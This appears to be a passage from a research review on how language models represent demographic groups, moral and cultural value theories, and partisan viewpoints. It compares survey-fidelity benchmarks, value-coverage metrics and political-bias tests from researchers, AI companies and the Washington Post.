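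Averaging over models can also hide differences between groups. On the science and health questions, the average scores for three age groups fall between 84.0 and 84.4. But Claude's score drops from 95.2 for people under 30 to 88.6 for people aged 50 and over, while OLMo's rises from 56.6 to 63.7. By the triangle inequality, the youngest and oldest groups must differ by at least 7 points on these questions, despite their near-equal averages.

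Kambhatla and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to correct the percentages that the language models wrote. This raised the score in 94.8 percent of the settings they tried, and one to ten examples were often enough. The correction also changed the world region that appeared best represented from Western Europe to Western Africa. Naming the group in the prompt did not consistently help.

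### Matching averages without matching differences

A model can score well on every group without learning anything about how the groups differ. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested this with four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They crossed country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status to form up to 687 groups. Their baseline assigned every group the average answer shares over all groups. It had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and matched or beat the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4, in 157 of 164 combinations of model, question and method of obtaining answers.

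To detect this, da Silva and colleagues added two measures. Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are in the model's answers with how far apart they are in the survey. Structure is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances across all pairs of groups. It is high when groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model's answers. Across the 164 combinations, median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06.

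A model can respond strongly to demographic labels and still assign the differences to the wrong groups. When da Silva and colleagues examined models without cultural fine-tuning, 43 of 52 combinations made the groups too similar and nine made them too different. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1.

The overall fidelity score is the geometric mean of accuracy, adaptability and structure, so one weak component lowers the score more than it would with an arithmetic mean. Using an arithmetic mean would raise the average score from 0.24 to 0.45 for the same answers and groups.

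In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that match a group's answers to separate questions also reproduce how those answers correlate. In human surveys, for example, groups that place more importance on family may also show more respect for authority. Theories that describe cultures along a few dimensions depend on these correlations.

One study used 193 World Values Survey questions to compare two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, represent ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. The first was to tell the model to answer as a member of the group. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT came closer to the share of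 people who chose each answer.

Williams and colleagues then calculated how strongly the ten groups' average answers were correlated for every pair of questions. They did this for the survey and for each method, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no numerical order. The resulting pattern for OpinionGPT had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human pattern, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model. The patterns from two random halves of the survey respondents had a correlation of 0.999, so sampling noise in the human data can't explain the poor results.

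The method that did better on answer shares therefore did worse on the relationships between answers, and neither did well. However, the correlations describe how ten group averages vary together, which can differ from how individual people's opinions go together. They also depend on the groups chosen, so adding religious groups or dividing the Middle East into countries would change the human pattern that the models are supposed to match.

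### Countries as proxies for cultures

Evaluators often use a country to represent a culture because international surveys sample people by country. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a country's answers conceals considerable disagreement within it. In one of their examples, people were asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. Even with national differences this large, if the three samples were the same size, differences between the countries would account for only about 14 percent of the variance in choosing the economy, and disagreement among people in the same country would account for the rest.

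On another question, about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model to answer as someone from Russia, it gave that answer a probability of 74 percent. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of Russians chose it. The model exaggerated a national difference that barely existed for the first answer and almost eliminated the answer Russians chose most often.

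Disagreement within countries is common across the dataset. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 28,763 combinations of question and country, covering 131 countries. In 56.8 percent of them, no answer had the support of more than 60 percent of respondents. The two questions discussed earlier can't show how much opinion usually varies within and between countries, because they were picked to illustrate a model's errors.

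Moving a model closer to a country's average response may not make it represent groups within that country more faithfully. Da Silva and colleagues trained six models on Mexican answers to other survey questions. On average, the models moved 0.038 closer to the average Mexican response, but their fidelity score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010. Training on German answers did not improve average fidelity within Germany either.

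Defining a culture by language or world region can combine people whom a country-level benchmark would separate. CultureLLM, an earlier project, pooled Mexicans and Argentines in its Spanish-language training data. Da Silva and colleagues wanted to represent Mexico, so they rebuilt that data from Mexican answers alone. A single category for Africa would likewise hide differences in the results from Kambhatla and colleagues, where average scores within the continent ranged from 69.7 for Central Africa to 81.1 for Eastern Africa.

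Durmus and colleagues tested both country and language prompts on the same model, but translating a question changes only the model's input, and people were still grouped by country. Kambhatla and colleagues compared answers by world region but not by language. Neither study scored one fixed set of answers against people grouped by country, by language and by cultural region, which is necessary to measure how the choice among the three affects the score.

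### Combining attributes and losing respondents

Grouping people by a single attribute puts very different people together. "Women" includes young graduates in cities and retired farmers, so researchers often want to combine attributes such as sex, age and education. Kambhatla and colleagues used only single attributes because of the cost.

Dividing a survey sample by demography soon produces small groups. Wu and colleagues modelled about 918,000 combinations of question, country and demographic group, or roughly 32 groups for each question in each country. If a national sample of 1,000 people were divided equally among them, each group would have about 31 people. If half of a group chose one answer, the standard error of that share would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the whole sample.

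Wu and colleagues lacked reliable figures for how many people in every country had each combination of attributes, so they estimated them by multiplying the shares for the separate attributes. If 20 percent of a population is over 65 and 30 percent has a degree, the estimate for graduates over 65 is 6 percent. This is too high if older people are less likely to have degrees. A language model then removed combinations it classified as implausible, which could have excluded real minorities.

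For each remaining group, Wu and colleagues had a model write several perspectives, predict an answer distribution from each and average the results. They checked the predictions against individual survey records, which were available for 79 percent of the groups. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.381 to 0.267 for the groups, and from 0.314 to 0.211 for whole countries. People with the same age, sex, education and religion evidently disagree enough that one perspective represents them poorly. Each country distance is smaller than the corresponding group distance, as expected if errors in different groups partly cancel out.

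Wu and colleagues estimated a country's answer shares slightly more accurately when they weighted all groups equally than when they weighted them by size, even though the true shares reflect group size. For one model, the distance from the true shares was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with size weights. Predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst predictions. This is a reason to use equal weights to correct for this kind of error, but it is irrelevant to whether small groups deserve as much weight as large ones.

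### How the group that gives feedback changes a model

Demographic categories can also affect a model before anyone evaluates it, because developers train models on human ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings. Men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

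The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on a group's toxicity ratings did not significantly affect emotional awareness, nor did training on its emotional awareness ratings significantly affect toxicity.

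These differences do not mean that one group teaches a model better values, because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' standards than others'. A model trained to satisfy Black participants could lose points for following their standards. Scoring each model with new ratings from the group that trained it would test this.

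Ali and colleagues also found that how they treated ratings could matter more than who provided them. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's rating for each response. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the effect of changing the raters' gender. Reducing the five-point scale to two categories and dropping neutral ratings lowered the toxicity reduction to 0.198, a loss of 0.044, which is slightly larger than the gender effect.

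The group effects were probably modest partly because people within each group disagreed so much. Within the six groups, Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Knowing that someone is liberal or female therefore gives only a rough idea of how they will rate a response.

### The case for demographic categories

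Demographic groups are often too mixed to represent a single viewpoint, but they have practical advantages. Anyone can read the survey question that sorts respondents by party or education. Other researchers can recalculate each group's answer shares from published survey data, so they can check an evaluator's claim that a model represents older people or Republicans. They can also use the same groups for questions about guns, religion or health.

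The categories also help identify people who were left out when a model was built. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models matched people over 65 poorly. They note that, according to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early feedback-trained model, almost none of the people who provided its feedback were over 65. The missing raters may not have caused the low scores, because models without feedback training also scored badly, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute the pattern to older people's answers being less evenly spread. Whatever explains the scores, a developer can correct the shortage of older raters by recruiting more of them.

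Ali and colleagues recommend regular audits of which demographic groups dominate the feedback. An audit can be done even when members of a group disagree, because it requires only records of who took part. Those records are much easier to obtain than a complete list of each group's views.

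## Questionnaires and value lists built on moral and cultural theories

Age and party describe people, so an evaluator who wants to sort views needs other categories. Theories in psychology and cross-cultural research provide lists of values that can be used instead. Some researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people and derive a profile of values from its ratings. Others check which of the listed values appear in an answer the model has written, which is a form of coverage.

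### The main theories and what they leave out

Moral foundations theory traces moral judgments to a few intuitions. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek distinguished five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives valued all five more equally. The theory's first questionnaire, MFQ-30, appeared in 2011 and has six items per foundation. Haidt later added liberty as a sixth foundation, which MFQ-30 does not measure.

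*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second questionnaire, MFQ-2. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. MFQ-2 replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises equality as concerning equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as concerning reward in line with merit or contribution. MFQ-2 still does not include liberty as a foundation.

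Oliver Scott Curry, Matthew Jones Chesters and Caspar Van Lissa tested a rival list in *Mapping Morality with a Compass* (2019). Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of living together. It has seven categories: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. It has no separate category for purity or for care in general. But the objection that a tax takes what belongs to others fits under property, whereas in moral foundations theory it would have to go under fairness or liberty.

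Shalom Schwartz's theory covers life goals in general. The 1992 version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), Schwartz identified them from a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered. A 2012 version, based on 6,059 people in ten countries, has nineteen values. For example, it divides universalism into concern for other people, protection of nature and tolerance. Neither version has a category for fairness. Equality falls under universalism, and no value exactly matches the idea that people should get what they have earned.

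Two other frameworks, designed to compare countries, rely on national averages. Geert Hofstede's has six dimensions, which *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists as individualism–collectivism, power distance, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity–femininity, long-term orientation and indulgence–restraint. The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Its ten survey indicators cover topics such as religion, abortion and trust, but not taxation.

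### One answer about taxation under four lists

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise income tax on high earners. Its answer could include three arguments:

- **Need:** the money would pay for food and health care for people who cannot afford them.
- **Equality:** the tax would narrow the gap between rich and poor.
- **Merit:** people who work harder or take more risks deserve to keep what they earn.

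Answer A gives all three arguments, B gives need and equality, and C gives equality and merit. Under the five foundations of MFQ-30, need counts as care, while equality and merit both count as fairness. MFQ-2 puts each argument in its own category. Under Schwartz's values, need and equality both count as universalism, because benevolence covers only people one is close to. Merit fits best under achievement. Schwartz's nineteen-value version does not separate need from equality either, since both express concern for other people.

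| List | Categories | A: all three | B: need, equality | C: equality, merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-30 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| MFQ-2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Schwartz, nineteen values | 19 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Every row uses the same question, answers and formula. B scores higher than C under MFQ-30, the same under MFQ-2 and lower under both of Schwartz's lists. A and B also score the same under MFQ-30, although B omits the only argument against the tax.

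The only change between the first two rows is that one category is split into two. A matches one more category and rises from 2/5 to 3/6, while B still matches two and falls from 2/5 to 2/6. Switching to Schwartz's values also changes what the score measures, because an answer now scores lower for leaving out pleasure and excitement, which have little to do with tax. A matches two categories under both MFQ-30 and the ten values, so the longer list alone halves its score. The comparison also depends on how the evaluator classifies each argument. Classifying need under benevolence, for example, would give B 0.20 on the ten-value list, the same as C.

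If an evaluator gave a model the two moral foundations questionnaires instead of applying their lists to a finished answer, both the questions and the categories would change.

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five steps and two possible actions per step. Three language models labelled all 33,020 actions twice, once with six moral foundations (the original five plus liberty) and once with Schwartz's ten values. Care was the most common foundation, with 38 percent of the actions, and benevolence was the most common Schwartz value, with 26 percent. The effective number of categories, an entropy-based measure of diversity, works out at about 4.8 for the foundations and 8.1 for the values, so the actions look two thirds more diverse under Schwartz's list. The labels also depended on which model assigned them. GPT-4o-mini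 labelled 11,595 actions as care, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 13,866.

### Whether models' answers have the human structure

Questionnaires usually measure a respondent's priorities rather than the breadth of their values. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes the standard scoring for Schwartz's nineteen values, which have three items each. The scorer averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the person's average over all 57 items, so the nineteen scores always add up to zero. A model that gives every item the top rating scores zero on all nineteen values, and so does a model that gives every item the bottom rating.

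The categories also need to mean the same thing for models as for people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, explains that comparisons between populations are invalid without it. A common check is factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the expected human pattern in 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37.

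Models reproduce part of this pattern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. As in people, models that rated violations of loyalty as more wrong tended to do the same for authority and sanctity. But care and fairness did not correlate strongly. Care correlated with authority and sanctity instead, perhaps because developers train all models to avoid toxic output. These correlations are rough because the study covered only 21 models from six companies.

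Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. Their factor analysis kept two dimensions for MFQ-30 and three for Schwartz's values. The two MFQ-30 dimensions could match the human division that separates care and fairness from the other three foundations, but the number of dimensions alone cannot show that. The MFQ-30 analysis also had barely more respondents (34 models) than questions (32).

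A single component explained 47.1 percent of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed inner experiences, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. Two models may therefore get different moral profiles because one more readily describes itself as having feelings.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tested Schwartz's structure on free text instead of ratings. They ran 33 models with 21 prompts each and measured the values in the output. Schwartz's ten values scored 0.23 on the comparative fit index, and his four broader groups scored 0.56. A new list of five factors, derived from model output, scored 0.68. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.9. The comparison gives the new list an advantage, because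 Ye and colleagues built it from half of the same data and used a text-similarity program to assign values to Schwartz's categories. On another measure of fit, the new list did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's.

Other studies also have mixed results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal states of 14 models and did not find the two groups that moral foundations form in humans, though care and sanctity were distinct in nearly all the models. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models cultural identities and did find a difference between the groups. Care and fairness varied little with culture, while loyalty, authority and purity varied more.

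*Tracing Moral Foundations* notes that the two groups are not stable across human cultures either, so the absence of this human pattern in models is not always a fault. A good match also proves little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that even random factor solutions for model data can pass 0.85 on a standard similarity measure, which is the usual threshold for a fair match.

### Whether two theories rank models alike

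No published study appears to have ranked the same models under two of these theories and compared the rankings, though two studies have most of the data needed to do so.

Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models both MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On both, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. A model's country of origin made no significant difference to this lean on MFQ-2, but Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers on the survey questions. The two sets differed in their questions and human respondents as well as their categories, so this discrepancy is weak evidence about the theories. Five models refused some of the survey questions, so a ranking on both sets would include only 15 models.

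The mix of items did affect the size of the gap between the two countries. Americans and the models both rated care very highly, but Chinese participants did not. When Haslett and colleagues removed the six care items, the models' lean towards American answers on MFQ-2 shrank by about a third. A questionnaire with a smaller share of care items would probably have shown a smaller lean.

Wu, Sheng and colleagues had nine models choose between the two actions at each step of their dilemmas. They rank the models separately on each moral foundation and each Schwartz value, so there is no overall ranking to compare between the theories. But their descriptions of some models change with the theory. They describe Gemini as highly volatile under moral foundations, because its ranks shifted a lot as the dilemmas became more intense. Under Schwartz's values, they group it with models that made targeted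 adjustments. DeepSeek was volatile under both theories, and GLM-4-Air was stable under both.

The longer list also made GLM-4-Air's choices look contradictory. The model preferred self-direction to conformity in 65 percent of cases, conformity to stimulation in 77 percent, and stimulation to self-direction in 80 percent, which forms a cycle. Its preferences among care, sanctity and fairness did not form a cycle, but Wu, Sheng and colleagues call them non-transitive because the model preferred care to fairness only narrowly.

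The cycle may be due to small samples. Ten values form 45 pairs and six foundations form 15, so each pair of values has, on average, a third as many dilemmas as each pair of foundations. For the rarest pairs, most of the reported rates are 20, 25, 40 or 50 percent, which suggests that some were calculated from only a few dilemmas.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multi-trait multi-method framework, which measures several traits, each in several ways, to separate real differences between models from effects of the test. Researchers could settle the question by applying this framework to moral theories. They would test whether models that score high on authority in MFQ-2 also score high on conformity in Schwartz's questionnaire, and whether that correlation is stronger than the one between unrelated values in the same questionnaire.

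### Checking answers against ValuePrism

ValuePrism, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues released in 2024, has a separate list of relevant values, rights and duties for each situation instead of a fixed list of categories. GPT-4 wrote the lists, which average about seven items. The list for "abstain from vaccination" includes health, autonomy and a duty to protect others.

Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced Modular Pluralism in the same year to cover more of these values. It combines a main language model with several smaller ones, each trained to represent a particular community or perspective. The smaller models generate comments on the situation, and the main model summarises them in one answer.

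The researchers score an answer with a text-entailment model, which is trained to classify whether one statement follows from another. The model compares each sentence of the answer with each listed value, and a value counts as covered if it follows from at least one sentence.

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,649 health situations with an average of 7.24 listed values each. It tested eight models, all now outdated. The table shows percentage coverage for three of them, with the average number of sentences per answer in brackets.

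| Model | No special instruction | Told to be pluralistic | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 (16.8) | 40.6 (17.9) | 22.2 (9.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 (11.8) | 27.4 (13.1) | 24.5 (10.7) |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 (9.2) | 32.2 (11.6) | 18.1 (5.2) |

Gemma had the best result in the study, covering 40.6 percent of the values, or about three of the seven listed. A simple instruction to be pluralistic beat Modular Pluralism for all eight models. The smaller models' comments together covered 47.8 percent of the values, but the final answers covered 15 to 25 percent, so much of the loss seems to occur in the summary.

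Length explains part of these differences. Shetty and colleagues point out that every extra sentence is another chance to match a value, and that the program can miss arguments when a summary packs several into one sentence. Across the 32 combinations of model and method for which they report both figures, the correlation between sentence count and coverage is about 0.81. Human judges also preferred the prompted answers to those from Modular Pluralism, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did.

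The main objection to this method is that it tests agreement with a list rather than with people. Ye and colleagues use a model trained on ValuePrism and report that three annotators unanimously approved 91 percent of the values it generated. That shows the values are plausible, but not that people who hold them would feel represented by an answer. For example, an answer could cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others while arguing only for vaccination. For this reason, Poole-Dayan and colleagues rely on participants' ratings instead of a fixed value list.

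A list can also require variety where there is little room for reasonable disagreement. One VITAL situation is "donating a kidney when i have only one". A living person cannot safely do this, yet an answer gains coverage by adding cultural and religious perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues warned of this kind of false balance.

### The case for a tested theory

Supporters of theory-based lists can reply that a tested theory allows comparisons across topics and studies. The six viewpoints that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found on gun control have no counterparts in a debate about taxation, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a model neglects the same kind of view on both topics. *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses Schwartz's theory because the theory's structure is comprehensive and validated. Researchers can also check new test items by correlating them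 with established questionnaires.

Schwartz's values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, and there is evidence that this structure also appears outside questionnaires. *Value Faces* (2026) measured the values people expressed in conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite ones. These correlations are modest but follow the predicted order.

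*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used a fixed list, Schwartz's ten values, to compare the morals that people and models drew from the same stories. Models overused values that were already common in people's answers, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. Categories invented separately for each story could not have shown this pattern. Kirgis's fixed set of scenes similarly made it possible to compare model generations, and larger, more capable models were further from the human average.

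This reply is stronger for lists applied to text than for questionnaires. Questionnaire scores are comparable between people and models only if the items work the same way for both, and the factor analyses give little reason to assume they do. When annotators look for universalism in a written answer, they apply the same definition whether a person or a model wrote it. The reply is a weak defense of ValuePrism, because ValuePrism's lists are also newly written for each situation.

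Even a well-tested theory may not determine how many categories to use. Moral foundations theory started with five foundations, then had six with the addition of liberty, then a different six in MFQ-2, so studies from different years are not always comparable. Schwartz and two co-authors described his values as a continuum, "like the circular continuum of colors". On that view, the lists of ten and nineteen values divide the same circle differently. The theory predicts which values will conflict, but it doesn't justify counting each one as a tenth or a nineteenth of a coverage score.

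## Political tests with two sides

Tests of political bias usually sort views into two categories, left and right, which is fewer than any theory of values uses. A model is balanced under these tests if it treats both sides equally, but evaluators disagree about what has to be equal. Some compare how slanted the public finds a model's answers, or how well the model serves requests from each side. Others check which side's arguments appear in an answer, or ask people on each side how much they approve of it.

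### Slant as the public sees it

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released Model Slant, a test in which ordinary Americans judge bias. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared pairs of anonymous answers and made 180,126 judgments of their slant.

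The researchers chose the topics, which included the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and made the two main parties the ends of the scale. The participants' judgments determined the midpoint, so an answer counts as neutral if people, on average, see no lean towards Democrats or Republicans.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second largest. The average perceived slants of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*,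 which covers major models released by late summer 2025, that Americans rated xAI's Grok the most left-wing.

One answer about the death penalty, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, favored abolition on the grounds that execution gives nobody a second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, a Google model's answer included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that US states remain divided. Participants found neutral answers like this less biased and trusted them more.

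This scale has no separate place for a third position. Suppose a model opposes the death penalty because, as many libertarians argue, no government should have the power to kill its citizens. If half the raters place the answer one step towards the Democrats and the other half one step towards the Republicans, its average score is zero, the same as for an answer that everyone considers neutral. A refusal can also have no slant, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, although it gives neither side what it wants. Hall also concedes that people may perceive a correct answer as biased.

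### The companies' own tests

OpenAI took the 100 topics for its test from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. It also wrote reference answers that follow its own rules on objectivity, so the company supplied the midpoint as well as the sides. The five faults that its grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for are:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
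- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one perspective at the expense of others
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers scored above zero. Emotionally charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's everyday answers show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few everyday questions are political.

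The five wordings of a topic are sometimes different questions. In OpenAI's example on family values, the neutral version is about whether young mothers are happy, while the mildly liberal version is about trusting women to make reproductive choices. A difference between their scores could come from the change in question as well as slant.

Anthropic's test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The pairs cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. One pair asks about healthcare policy, once from a Democratic and once from a Republican perspective. The main score, even-handedness, needs two poles but no midpoint, because the grader compares one reply with the other. In November 2025 Anthropic reported the following scores:

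| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic measures acknowledgment of opposing arguments and refusals separately from even-handedness. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 percent of its replies, compared with 34 percent for Grok 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. A model can therefore score high on even-handedness while seldom mentioning opposing arguments, as long as its replies are equally one-sided whichever side the user takes.

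The two companies' definitions can lead to different scores for a chatbot that agrees with every user. If it argued with equal skill for whichever side the user favoured, Anthropic's grader could give it a high even-handedness score, but OpenAI's would penalise it for amplifying the user's slant. The tests also treat third positions differently. A model that helped Democrats and Republicans but refused to defend a libertarian or socialist health plan would lose nothing in Anthropic's test if every pair set the two main parties against each other. OpenAI's grader penalises answers that omit legitimate perspectives, so it could mark a model down for leaving out a third position, depending on which perspectives it counts as legitimate.

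Both companies use language models as graders, mainly their own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Agreement between graders is weak evidence that the public would agree with them. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict people's perceptions of slant.

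Stray and colleagues criticise the company tests for using only the US liberal–conservative divide, leaving out human evaluations and having opaque methods. The last criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published its dataset and grading instructions.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya (a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles"), 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only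 left-leaning arguments in the other 7 percent.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, refers to 180 labels for the six models, which is 30 answers each. The gap between Claude and Grok is therefore one answer.

The *Post* also decided which positions counted as left and right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. According to the critique, "yes" is not a consensus position on the American right, and most conservatives would also reject authoritarianism or a ban on labour unions. Yet the *Post* labelled a model left-only if it gave no argument for such a position. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, which helped its score but was arguably false balance.

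The *Post* told the models to answer in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level. The critique repeated the test with several answers per question and removed these constraints step by step. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
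| Replication without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

With all of the *Post*'s instructions, the replication gave 38.0 percent for Claude and a result similar to the *Post*'s for GPT-5.5. The final row includes only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging by the number of answers scored, this filter removed about a third of the questions.

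Removing the instructions changed the answers and removing fringe questions changed the question set, but the categories stayed the same. For the critique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then rescored the remaining answers for political preference instead of the presence of arguments. On this measure, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's leaned at least somewhat left. GPT-5.5 usually mentioned both sides but still tended to prefer one, and the *Post*'s three labels cannot detect that preference.

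### What each test counts as bias

| Test | Who chose the sides and topics | Midpoint | What counts as bias | Effect of a third position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Slant | Researchers | No perceived lean, on average | A perceived lean towards a party | Raters place it somewhere between the parties |
| OpenAI | The company, partly from party platforms | The company's standard of objectivity | Any of five faults in a reply | Omitting it may be a fault |
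| Anthropic | The company | None | Better help for one side than the other | None, unless a prompt asks for it |
| *Washington Post* | Journalists | Both sides' arguments present | Arguments from one side only | None, unless it resembles left or right |

These differences could explain why Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in the same year that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing model. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when a question doesn't specify a side. The tests also used different questions and sometimes different versions of a model.

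### US rules on buying "unbiased" AI

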